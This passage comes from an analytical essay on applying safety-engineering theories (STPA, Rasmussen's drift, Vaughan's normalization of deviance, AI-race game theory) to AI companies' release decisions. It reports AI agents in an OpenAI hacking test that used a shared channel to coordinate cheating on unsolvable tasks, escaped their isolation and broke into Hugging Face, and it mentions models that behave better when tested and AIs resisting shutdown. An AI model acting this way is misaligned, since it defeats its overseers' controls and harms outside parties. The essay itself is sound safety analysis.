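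| Major accidents are random coincidences | Systems tend to migrate towards higher risk | Yes |
| People must assign blame in order to learn | Blame gets in the way of understanding | Yes |

The entries missing from the textbook's table are awkward for the textbook. Earlier in the same chapter, Hendrycks measures safeguards in nines of reliability and multiplies their failure rates, a kind of calculation Leveson distrusts. The missing lesson about software applies most directly to companies whose product is software. A developer could accept everything in the table and still report a model's high score on a safety test as evidence that the model is safe to use.

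The largest omission is the method for analyzing hazards with STAMP, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Hendrycks covers in a single paragraph. He mentions identifying hazards and constructing a control structure, but not the later steps, in which an analyst works out how each decision could become dangerous and why somebody might make it anyway.

### A release decision, step by step

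Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains the four-step method to engineers starting on a real project. Suppose an AI company uses it to examine how it decides whether to offer a new model to the public.

The analyst first identifies losses, the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. A full analysis would list several, but this example uses only the death or serious injury of members of the public. The analyst then identifies hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the public can use a model able to help make a biological weapon, without safeguards that reliably prevent such help. The existence of terrorists is not a hazard in this sense, because the company has no control over it. The resulting constraint is that the company must not make such a model available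 without those safeguards.

The second step is to draw the control structure. For each controller, the analyst asks what actions it can take and what information it needs.

| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Require tests and reports, order a withdrawal | Incident reports, results from outside evaluators |
| Company board | Set conditions for release, give the release committee authority | Audits, warnings from the chief risk officer |
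| Release committee | Approve, limit, delay or withdraw a model | Test results, a list of what nobody has tested |
| Engineering team | Set filters and access limits, switch the model off | Monitoring, reports from users |

In the third step, analysts check whether each control action could cause a hazard in any of four ways. For the committee's power to approve a release, they might find the following.

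| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | The committee rejects a safer model, so a more dangerous one stays in use |
| The controller takes the action when it is unsafe | The committee approves a model whose safeguards a determined user can get past |
| The timing or order is wrong | The committee approves the model before the biological tests are finished |
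| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The approval remains in force after engineers give the model new tools |

The cases in the first and last rows are easy to miss because people worried about reckless releases may not think of a refusal as dangerous, and those who see a release as a single event may not ask when the approval should expire.

In the last step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about. For example, the committee might approve a model with weak safeguards because it read a favourable report about an earlier version, or because the model behaves better in tests than in use. In both cases the committee, like the lander's computer, acts sensibly on misleading feedback. The committee might also understand the danger but lack the authority to delay a launch that the chief executive has already announced. Or it might make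 the right decision, but an engineer might then turn on the model without the filters the committee required.

Each scenario leads to a different requirement. The company should test the exact version it plans to release and look for signs that the model behaves differently when tested. The committee needs the power to delay a release without the chief executive's consent. Someone has to check that the settings in use match those the committee approved, and every approval should lapse when the model or its tools change. Releasing the model to a few users first would give the committee better feedback and more time to respond. Hendrycks also recommends this, for other reasons.

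Most of the Overview's advice on how to organize a company fits into this structure. For example, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team both provide feedback. STPA adds the questions of what they can see, what they can stop, and what might mislead them. In the Overview's story of a careless company, the chief risk officer sees the danger but cannot stop the release, so the company has feedback but lacks control.

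The analysis also has to continue after release. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book, points out that safe designs often become unsafe when a change violates an assumption behind the original analysis. Engineers have to record their assumptions where others can find them, and repeat or update the analysis when the system or its surroundings change. For a company that updates its models every few weeks, this could be the most expensive part of the method.

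### What analysts have found in AI systems

Little evidence exists on how well STPA works for AI, and much of it comes from people who favour the method. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) made one of the most detailed attempts to apply it to AI. He noted that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but did not describe any systematic way of identifying hazards. He then applied STPA to an argument, outlined by other researchers, that a company could safely do its own research with an AI agent it did not fully trust.

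Mylius found possible technical, human and organizational causes of harm that the outline had not spelled out. In one scenario, security staff know they should shut the system down but lack the authority to do so when research managers object. Another scenario requires both a technical weakness and a human one, so an analyst who studied the software and the staff separately might miss it.

These results are encouraging but weak. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so gaps in it were easy to find. Mylius worked from a published description, not a real company's system, and traced only a few examples in full. He did not compare STPA with another systematic method, which he accepts might have found the same causes. He recommends that companies try STPA on one threat and record the cost and any new hazards it reveals.

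The best industry evidence Mylius cites is about keeping software services running. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found several defects. The 2021 report on the pilot says that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, co-wrote that report. In an early test of the method, Leveson (2003) found it more complete than a fault tree and also applied it to the organizations behind a public water supply. An independent comparison would be more convincing than either study.

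Analysts also need skill, especially in the last step. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure, partly to help newcomers who may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. The method makes an incomplete list easier to notice than brainstorming does, but it does not guarantee a complete one.

The results are less clear for AI's social effects. Rismani, Shelby and others found in 2023 that practitioners struggled to connect controls on single components with hazards of the whole system, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026). In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that engineers have usually applied STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash. They think the method needs adapting for AI, because people disagree about which outcomes count as harm. This disagreement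 is a serious difficulty when analyzing biased hiring software or offensive images, but it matters less for the catastrophes that concern CAIS, because hardly anyone disputes that mass death is a loss.

STPA also fits poorly with CAIS's division of risk into four sources. Mylius avoids the word "accident" to include deliberate misuse, and INCOSE's slides count intentional losses as accidents. In the release example, the constraint is the same whether the weapon-maker is a terrorist or a careless student. Competition is one reason a committee might approve a dangerous model, and a rogue AI would be a process that its controllers can no longer observe or influence. If Leveson is right, organizational failure is part of the explanation for why the people who should have stopped any of the other three didn't, rather than a separate source of catastrophe.

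### Vocabulary without the discipline

Leveson's approach comes from System Safety, a field she distinguishes from safety engineering in general. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) says that engineers in aerospace and defence have used it for some 70 years to manage the most dangerous systems of their time. Several researchers who draw on it think that AI researchers talk about safety without having learned the field's main lessons.

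Dobbe mainly criticises research that looks for safety inside the AI model, such as the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. He describes an argument he made with Inioluwa Deborah Raji about software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers can adjust such a model to reduce bias in its predictions, but if the police use the predictions in a biased way, they will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily. Those arrests become training data for the next model. Correcting the model alone cannot break this loop, because it also depends on what the police do.

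Dobbe also applies the four conditions for control to a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. A risk-classification system played a part. In his analysis, officials acted on illegitimate information, had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards against one. More accurate software might have led to fewer false accusations, but families would still have needed a way to contest them.

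According to Kroll and colleagues, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued in 2023 that alignment and fine-tuning describe how developers want a system to function and should not count as safety measures. On this view, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is more like writing a specification than building a barrier. This seems too strict, since a model that refuses does prevent some harm, but it is a useful warning against treating generally good behaviour as proof that a particular hazard is under control. Khlaaf has also proposed using STPA to study the interactions between an AI system's parts.

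Kroll and colleagues go furthest, arguing that a system that causes harm is unsafe however well it scores on AUC, the common measure of a model's accuracy that appears in their title. They complain that many AI researchers treat the technology as so new that they must reinvent safety from scratch, and they cite 2021 work by Hendrycks and others as an example. This criticism is unfair to Hendrycks's later work, where he draws on safety engineering at length, and even *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, from 2021, discussed earlier industrial disasters.

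Another criticism from Kroll and colleagues fits CAIS better. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn that engineers often treat culture as something an organization can install, like an operating system. The Overview comes close to this when it draws safety culture as one of five layers of defence. Kroll and colleagues think a culture of open discussion is necessary but not sufficient, because people may be free to raise a concern and still have no effect on the decision. In their view, the organization must also agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive.

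Many large internet companies set an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail. If a team exceeds the limit, it has to delay new features. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but the companies deliberately make that difficult. A release committee could work the same way if the board decided before testing which results would block a release. Such a rule is more demanding than telling staff to have a questioning attitude, and easier for an outsider to check.

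Kroll and colleagues also reject the study of existential risk, at least when it concerns hypothetical future inventions and draws attention away from present systems. Their own tradition does not require this, because STPA starts from the losses people want to prevent, and analysts can apply it before a system exists. Engineers can work to prevent an accidental nuclear detonation, for example, without waiting for one to happen. The critics' stronger point is that a catastrophe would have to come about through real organizations and machines, and that anyone who fears one should be able to describe how.

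### How far the method transfers

The critics would agree with much of Hendrycks's warning against copying safety methods from rockets or power plants, and they are cautious about Leveson's methods too. Dobbe writes that it would be naive to think anyone can apply Leveson's strategies to AI straightforwardly. Kroll and colleagues list whether STAMP's usefulness will carry over to AI at all as an open question.

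Hendrycks's warning is not a good reason to leave out STPA, however. The approach was developed partly around rockets, but nothing in the method is specific to them, and engineers have used it for water supplies and internet services. They also need it to apply the general theory of sociotechnical systems that he recommends. Almost any accident can count as a failure to enforce some constraint, so STAMP has the same weakness as Reason's model: it fits every disaster without predicting any particular one. STPA's results are easier to test, because engineers can check whether it reveals, at a reasonable cost, hazards that other methods miss.

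The more serious doubts concern machine learning. Kroll and colleagues ask whether the tools must change for systems that developers specify through examples instead of explicit rules. A short rule could have fixed the flaw in the Mars Polar Lander once an engineer understood it. The rule that a model must never help make a pathogen is just as short, but nobody can write it into the model and inspect it. Developers have to train the model to follow the rule, and can then test only a small share of the requests that users might make.

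STAMP also requires everyone who controls a process to have an adequate model of it, but nobody fully understands how a large AI model works. The release committee therefore has to rely on tests whose meaning may be uncertain. STAMP does not provide the missing knowledge, but it explains more precisely than Perrow's theory why the lack of it is dangerous. People who cannot tell what state a system is in may mistake a harmful action for a safe one.

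Kroll and colleagues also worry that an organization might mistake a completed analysis for a safe system, especially if the analysis is very detailed. They acknowledge Perrow's concern that extra controls add complexity, but accept Leveson's answer that engineers should derive each control from an explicit model of the system and remove hazards altogether where they can. For AI, this often means placing constraints around the model, for instance by denying it access to certain tools or data. It is unclear whether such constraints could hold a much more capable system.

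The only sure way to avoid some hazards is not to build or operate the system. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson writes that this may be the best way to enforce a safety constraint, though she recognizes that people may be unwilling to accept it. Dobbe likewise thinks that system safety could help people decide when using AI is a good idea. The textbook's account of STAMP does not mention the option of not building or operating a system. An analysis of a release decision has to include it, because a committee that cannot state a constraint it can enforce has no grounds for approving the model.

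## Drift into failure and the AI race

A committee with the authority and information to stop a dangerous release can still become lax over the years. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen thought organizations under pressure tend to drift this way unless something counteracts it. CAIS also makes pressure central to its account of AI risk, but explains it mainly with game theory and evolution, and counts the AI race and organizational accidents as separate sources of catastrophe. If Rasmussen is right about how accidents happen, the two are hard to separate.

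### How work moves towards the edge of safety

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organization fails financially beyond the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second. The third is the boundary of safe performance, and crossing it can cause an accident if the crossing can't be reversed. Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of molecules in a gas.

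Two pressures make the variations add up to drift in one direction. Managers want lower costs, which moves work away from financial failure, and staff want to save effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push work towards the boundary of safe performance, even when nobody is reckless.

People seldom notice that they are approaching that boundary. Several safeguards usually protect a hazardous process, so someone who skips one check sees no effect. How close the organization is to an accident depends on which other checks people elsewhere have neglected. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, whose designers, planners and managers were each trying to be cost-effective in their own department. Once safeguards have eroded in this way, he argues, an ordinary mistake can set off the disaster. Without that mistake, another would very likely have set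 it off at some other time.

James Reason's latent conditions also lie hidden for years before an accident. Rasmussen adds a reason for them to accumulate. He argues that defences are likely to decay systematically wherever pressure to cut costs dominates, so a company that installs five good safeguards should not expect all five to still be good a decade later.

He doubted two of the usual remedies. If engineers widen the margin of safety, people tend to use it up, as he thought they had done with radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars. Safety campaigns counter the pressure only while they last. He thought it more promising to find out where the boundary lies, make it visible to workers, and let them practise coping near it. This would be hard for an AI company because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, new abilities can emerge suddenly in training, so a developer may pass a dangerous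 milestone without knowing it. The boundary may therefore move closer even if the company's practices don't change.

Rasmussen drew on several accidents, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Herald*. This evidence leaves out every organization that moved towards the boundary and then turned back, so its bias is the opposite of that in studies of high-reliability organizations. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the movement he described. The simulation shows that his assumptions lead to his conclusion, but not how often those assumptions hold in real organizations.

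In the textbook, Hendrycks presents Rasmussen's work as a framework with six levels, from government down to the work itself, and a diagram for tracing who shared responsibility for an accident. He reports that systems can "migrate" into unsafe states under environmental pressure. He does not explain the three boundaries or the two pressures, which in Rasmussen's theory are why the migration goes in one direction.

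### Twenty small steps

Sidney Dekker's drift into failure model focuses on this migration. Hendrycks describes the model's central idea as decrementalism, in which safety deteriorates through small decisions that each seem to make no difference. The changes may also interact in ways nobody foresees, so people often discover the danger only when an accident happens.

Even without interactions, small changes add up quickly. If twenty changes each raise the risk of an accident by 10 per cent, the total effect is

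1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7

so the risk is almost seven times what it was. Suppose that a plant starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and makes one such change at the start of every year. By the twentieth year the annual risk is about 0.67 per cent. Even so, the chance of getting through all twenty years without an accident is about 94 per cent. The managers would probably have an unbroken safety record, and might cite it as a reason for the twenty-first change. Hendrycks makes a similar point about developers who relax their standards, suffer no accident, and conclude that the standards were unnecessary.

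The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If ten changes each raise the risk by 10 per cent and ten others each lower it by 10 per cent, the risk ends at 1.1¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 of its starting level, a slight improvement. An organization drifts into failure if something keeps selecting changes that save money or effort and rejecting those that require more of either, not simply if it changes a lot. This is why Rasmussen's two pressures are essential to the theory.

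Layers of defence make drift even harder to notice. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of hazards, so that 0.1 per cent get past all three. If the three departments responsible each let their own safeguard slip until it misses 20 per cent, 0.8 per cent get past. A department looking only at its own figures would see its miss rate double, but not the eightfold rise overall.

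### How NASA came to accept a damaged seal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how such changes look to the people who make them. Rubber-like O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas damaged some of these rings on flight after flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. The shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. The evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers from the company that made the boosters objected that the forecast cold might affect the O-rings. NASA's managers went ahead, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off.

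The official report on Challenger seemed to show that managers under pressure had knowingly taken a chance and broken rules to launch on time. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she believed this at first. She was looking for a case of organizational misconduct to add to a book, and Challenger seemed ideal. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all three had complied with NASA's rules. She dropped her hypothesis and used an archive of more than 122,000 pages to reconstruct the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. She concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

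She calls this process the normalization of deviance. People inside an organization come to treat as normal what outsiders would consider a dangerous departure from good practice. The seal was not supposed to be damaged at all, but once NASA had accepted a little damage, slightly more did not look like a new problem. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book for readers interested in patient safety, lists two causes she found besides the schedule: knowledge was scattered among separate parts of the organization, and staff explained away test results they did not want.

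Because the managers had followed the rules, a common kind of safety check, which asks only whether an organization complied with its procedures, would have found nothing wrong with those three decisions at NASA. The same could happen at an AI company whose auditors check its conduct against a safety policy that the company wrote itself and interprets from day to day. Someone from outside, or someone who remembers the company's earlier standards, would need to ask whether it would have accepted this year's test results three years ago.

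### A choice between extinction and defeat

Hendrycks and colleagues begin CAIS's explanation of the AI race with similar accidents at three companies that let competition undermine safety. In the 1960s Ford was losing American customers to foreign carmakers, so it planned to design and build a new model, the Pinto, in only 25 months. The car arrived ahead of schedule, but its petrol tank was near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision. Boeing, in a hurry to match a rival Airbus model, added a new flight-control system to the 737 MAX without adequately testing it or training pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed. At Bhopal in India, a Union Carbide subsidiary neglected maintenance and staff training as its profits fell. A gas leak there in December 1984 killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million.

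All three fit Rasmussen's account of cost pressure, and he cited Bhopal himself. Bhopal is not a very good example of a race, though, because its managers were saving money at a plant that had become less profitable, not hurrying to launch a product before a rival.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state whose military leaders estimate that a new AI weapon carries a 10 per cent risk of causing human extinction, but that without it they have a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If the leaders see defeat as a threat to their existence, they may rationally accept the 10 per cent risk.

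The choice is rational only under certain values. If extinction is *E* times as bad as defeat, building the weapon is better when

0.10 × *E* < 0.99

or when *E* is less than 9.9. A leader who considers extinction more than about ten times as bad as defeat should refuse the gamble. Most people would probably put the figure far above ten, since extinction kills everybody on both sides and all later generations never exist. The example works because leaders at war often treat defeat as the end of everything.

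The example also leaves out the rival's choice. Suppose each state that builds the weapon independently runs a 10 per cent risk of causing extinction, and neither defeats the other if both build it or both refrain. The table gives the chance that one of the states suffers extinction or defeat.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State refrains** | 0% | About 99% |
| **State builds** | 10% | 19% |

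A state that cares equally about both outcomes should build if its rival builds. If the rival refrains, the state should refrain too, because building would only add a risk. This is closer to a problem of trust than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. A reliable way to check what the rival is doing could solve the problem of trust. The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a state values supremacy enough to accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction when nobody threatens it.

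The Overview's own story about automated warfare illustrates the problem of trust better. Its military leaders would prefer a world with less automation, but they don't believe their adversaries will hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend international agreements with strong verification and enforcement. They also want safety regulation, which would keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones.

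### Selection without a selector

The other half of CAIS's theory of the race is evolutionary and comes largely from a 2023 paper by Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many different systems, base new models on successful old ones, imitate their rivals, and use some systems far more widely than others.

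Hendrycks and colleagues expect this process to favour selfish traits, meaning traits that expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense. A system can have such traits without bad intentions. It may become so essential to a power grid that switching it off would be disruptive, or people may grow fond of it and be likely to defend it. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it may bring in more money and spread further. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the AI systems themselves would win the race in the long run.

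The argument is weaker where people control what gets copied. Farmers have bred docile cattle for thousands of years, although selection in the wild might have favoured fiercer ones. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that competition forces developers to choose the most competitive systems rather than the safest. That is plausible where safety is expensive and customers cannot see it, but customers and regulators can also penalize systems that cheat or do damage. How strongly selection favours selfish traits is an empirical question that the three conditions alone do not settle.

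In both evolution and drift, many small variations arise, the environment favours some of them, and nobody chooses the result. The two differ mainly in where selection happens. Rasmussen's theory describes people in one organization adopting cheaper or easier ways of working, while in CAIS's theory the market also removes whole companies. A careful developer might therefore resist every temptation to drift and still lose its influence to a less careful one. Good management protects a company much better against drift than against losing its customers.

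In the textbook, Hendrycks connects the race with safety engineering in a list of systemic factors, the broad conditions that make accidents more or less likely:

- safety regulations
- social pressure
- faith in technical fixes
- competitive pressure
- the cost of safety measures
- safety culture

He gives competitive pressure two paragraphs there, explains that one competitor's low standards may lead others to lower theirs, and leaves the details to a later chapter on game theory. The textbook's chapter on safety engineering lists competition and poor safety culture among the conditions behind the same accidents, whereas the Overview treats the AI race and organizational failure as separate sources of catastrophe.

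CAIS gives the race much more weight than this short entry suggests. In the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues judge that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that companies and states did not cooperate to end their races. The accident theories therefore play little part in their explanation of the source of risk that worries them most.

### Was there no pressure on Challenger?

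The Overview uses Challenger as its leading example of a disaster without competition, because the space race had faded by 1986. Yet a few pages later, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Vaughan and blame the disaster on a culture in which keeping up the pace of launches came to matter more than safety. They add that this happened "despite the absence of competitive pressure".

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that NASA was under a great deal of pressure, and devoted a chapter of its 1986 report to the subject. NASA had promised routine, economical flights, and in 1985 it planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. The nine missions of 1985 already strained its resources, and it had scheduled 15 for 1986. Spare parts were in short supply, and some contract staff at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. About three weeks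 before Challenger's last flight, fatigue and shift work contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen from another shuttle less than five minutes before its planned lift-off.

Much of this pressure was commercial. NASA carried satellites for paying customers, and to meet its commitments to them it had to launch a certain number of flights each year, on time. The Rogers Commission thought such considerations "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". NASA usually agreed when customers wanted to change their dates, and one request to postpone a satellite altered the cargo of four flights. With the race to the Moon over, NASA also had to behave more like a business, and Congress and the White House wanted internationally competitive launch costs.

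Vaughan largely agreed with the Commission that the pressure existed, but disagreed about how it worked. *Theorizing disaster* says that the managers did not knowingly trade safety for the schedule. On her account, years of pressure had shaped what engineers and managers regarded as normal, so by the time of the launch nobody had to decide to be reckless. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports her warning, after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, that economic strain and schedule pressure persisted at NASA and that accidents tend to recur in such conditions. Challenger therefore illustrates drift very well, but it is a poor example of an accident without competitive pressure.

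Drift also differs from CAIS's theory of races. The military leaders who choose between extinction and defeat know the odds and accept them, much like the calculating managers in the story that Vaughan rejected. NASA's managers did not think they were gambling with the crew's lives. Changing incentives, for instance with a treaty or a fine, may stop people who knowingly take a risk, but it may not work on people who no longer see the risk and need somebody to show it to them.

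### Chernobyl and the electricity grid

Chernobyl supports the Overview better. Rasmussen included it among the accidents that followed from pressure for cost-effectiveness in an aggressive, competitive environment, but he only mentioned it, and the description hardly suits a state-run Soviet plant. The Overview's source is INSAG-7, a 1992 report by a group of nuclear safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It put much of the blame on the reactor's design, which was unstable at low power and had control rods that could briefly increase the reaction as they went in. It also found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, among designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

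Production did play a part. The plant had begun reducing power for its safety test on the afternoon of 25 April 1986 when the grid controller in Kiev asked it to keep supplying electricity. The delay lasted about nine hours and pushed the test into the night shift, which the Overview mentions was poorly prepared. But no one was acting under pressure from a rival. Such requests are ordinary at a power plant, and a safe reactor would have survived this one.

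The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is similar. The laboratory was military, so rivalry with the West may help explain why it was handling anthrax, but it does not explain why the staff failed to maintain the equipment that contained the spores.

### One cause or two?

These cases suggest that competition is one form of a general pressure to produce. Budgets, deadlines, national prestige and a boss's ambitions can also push work towards the boundary of safety. If so, the AI race is often a reason for an organizational accident, and the two look like earlier and later parts of one explanation rather than separate causes. The Overview accepts that a race can increase organizational risk.

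There are still good reasons to treat the two separately. Organizations respond differently to the same pressure. The Rogers Commission thought NASA might have coped with its "unrelenting pressure" if it had insisted on its earlier, thorough procedures. Instead, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion on the evening before the launch. A race can also do harm without an accident, if every company follows its procedures perfectly but they all hand more and more control to AI systems because their customers want it.

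To illustrate why the distinction matters, suppose a well-run AI company has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, poor management triples the risk, and a race triples it again.

| | No race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-run company** | 1% | 3% |
| **Poorly run company** | 3% | 9% |

The 9 per cent can't be split between the race and bad management, because either one alone adds two percentage points and four of the eight extra points appear only when both are present. It is still clear what to do, since removing either factor cuts the risk from 9 to 3 per cent. A company can improve its own management, but ending a race takes governments or an agreement among rivals.

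CAIS's division is therefore more useful as a list of places to intervene than as a list of "proximate causes". Competition usually contributes to an accident early on, by affecting budgets, deadlines, and what people come to regard as acceptable, and is rarely the immediate cause.

### What AI companies have changed

If AI companies are drifting, it might show up in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they say which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they require. Some revisions have loosened these commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to let itself adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival. In February 2026 Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the company's general promise to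 pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Other revisions have added protections, so the record does not show a steady decline. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover AI systems that could manipulate people on a large scale. The changes by OpenAI and Anthropic don't look much like drift, because they were large, public and deliberate. Both companies explained their changes as responses to what rivals might do, and game theory describes that reasoning better than Rasmussen's or Vaughan's work does.

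Drift is more likely in the daily decisions that such documents leave to staff, such as whether an ambiguous test result crosses a threshold, how long to look for hidden abilities, and which warnings to investigate. METR's reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds by July 2026, which suggests how hard it can be to tell when a threshold has been crossed. To find out whether standards are slipping, someone would have to compare how a company judged similar results in different years, and published frameworks do not contain that information.

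By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were openly worried about the race. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. Its signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI as saying it hoped to contribute to this work.

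The statement came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training. He later said that developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to prepare. The episode fits Rasmussen's view that people often learn where a boundary is by crossing it. The pause also shows that a leading company can stop for a while without an agreement, though a company sacrifices much less in a brief pause after an embarrassing incident than in a long one.

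The signatories asked for the means to arrange a slowdown, not for an immediate one. This makes sense if the race is a problem of trust, because companies and states willing to stop together still need a way to check that the others have stopped. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios calls it, checking is not enough, and someone must also be able to punish those who continue.

Laws could help with both the race and drift. A government might require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and take the power to block risky training. Rules that applied to every company would reduce the advantage of being careless, and outside evaluators might notice risks that staff have come to accept. Rasmussen would probably have expected the pressure to reappear in disputes over definitions, such as whether a new model differs enough from the last one to need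 a fresh assessment.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, had proposed another way of changing the incentives, in which states would deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligent AI. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. The threat is supposed to make such a bid pointless, so it might work even between states that do not trust each other. But it does little about the ordinary accidents that careless laboratories cause. The Overview had quoted Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who warned that "deterrence is a strategy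 for reducing attacks, not accidents". The threat of sabotage also gives states a new reason to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

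## Two AI accidents read through the models

The accident theories in CAIS's texts come from work on reactors, ships and spacecraft. Two accidents at OpenAI show how well these theories fit AI. In 2019 a programming mistake made a language model write the worst text it could. Hendrycks and colleagues use this case as an example in the Overview. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. This happened three years after Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the Overview, so they could not have picked their theories to suit it.

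### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 model to continue passages from books in a style that people preferred, such as a more positive tone. Human raters picked the best of four continuations, and a second model learned to predict their choices and give any text a score, *r*. Maximizing this score alone would have led to incoherent writing, so the researchers subtracted a penalty:

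*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*))

Here *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to continuation *y* of passage *x*, and *ρ*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the original model gave it. The penalty grows as the model in training moves away from ordinary language, and *β* sets the penalty's weight.

While the team was reorganizing its code, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because reversing the whole formula rewards a model for abandoning ordinary language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty was reversed twice and kept its original effect. Some invented scores, with *p* for the penalty, show the difference.

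| Text | *r* | *p* | Correct formula, *r* − *p* | Whole formula reversed, −*r* + *p* | As in the accident, −*r* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant story | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Sexually explicit story | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | **11** | −9 |

Raters followed their instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, but the model soon wrote only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

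Ziegler and colleagues compare the missing safeguard to the Andon cord at Toyota, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. A similar mechanism would have let any rater stop the training. The comparison implies that raters saw the text while there was still time to act. However, their instructions were to rate explicit text low, so the first few examples may not have looked like an emergency. Someone would also have had to tell them that an unbroken run of such text was a reason to stop the training.

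### The break-in at Hugging Face

The 2026 accident began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see what its models could do at their best, and relied instead on isolation, which was meant to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) still described the setting as a "highly isolated environment".

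Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent came from the unsolved group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

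Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days spent at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The three found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

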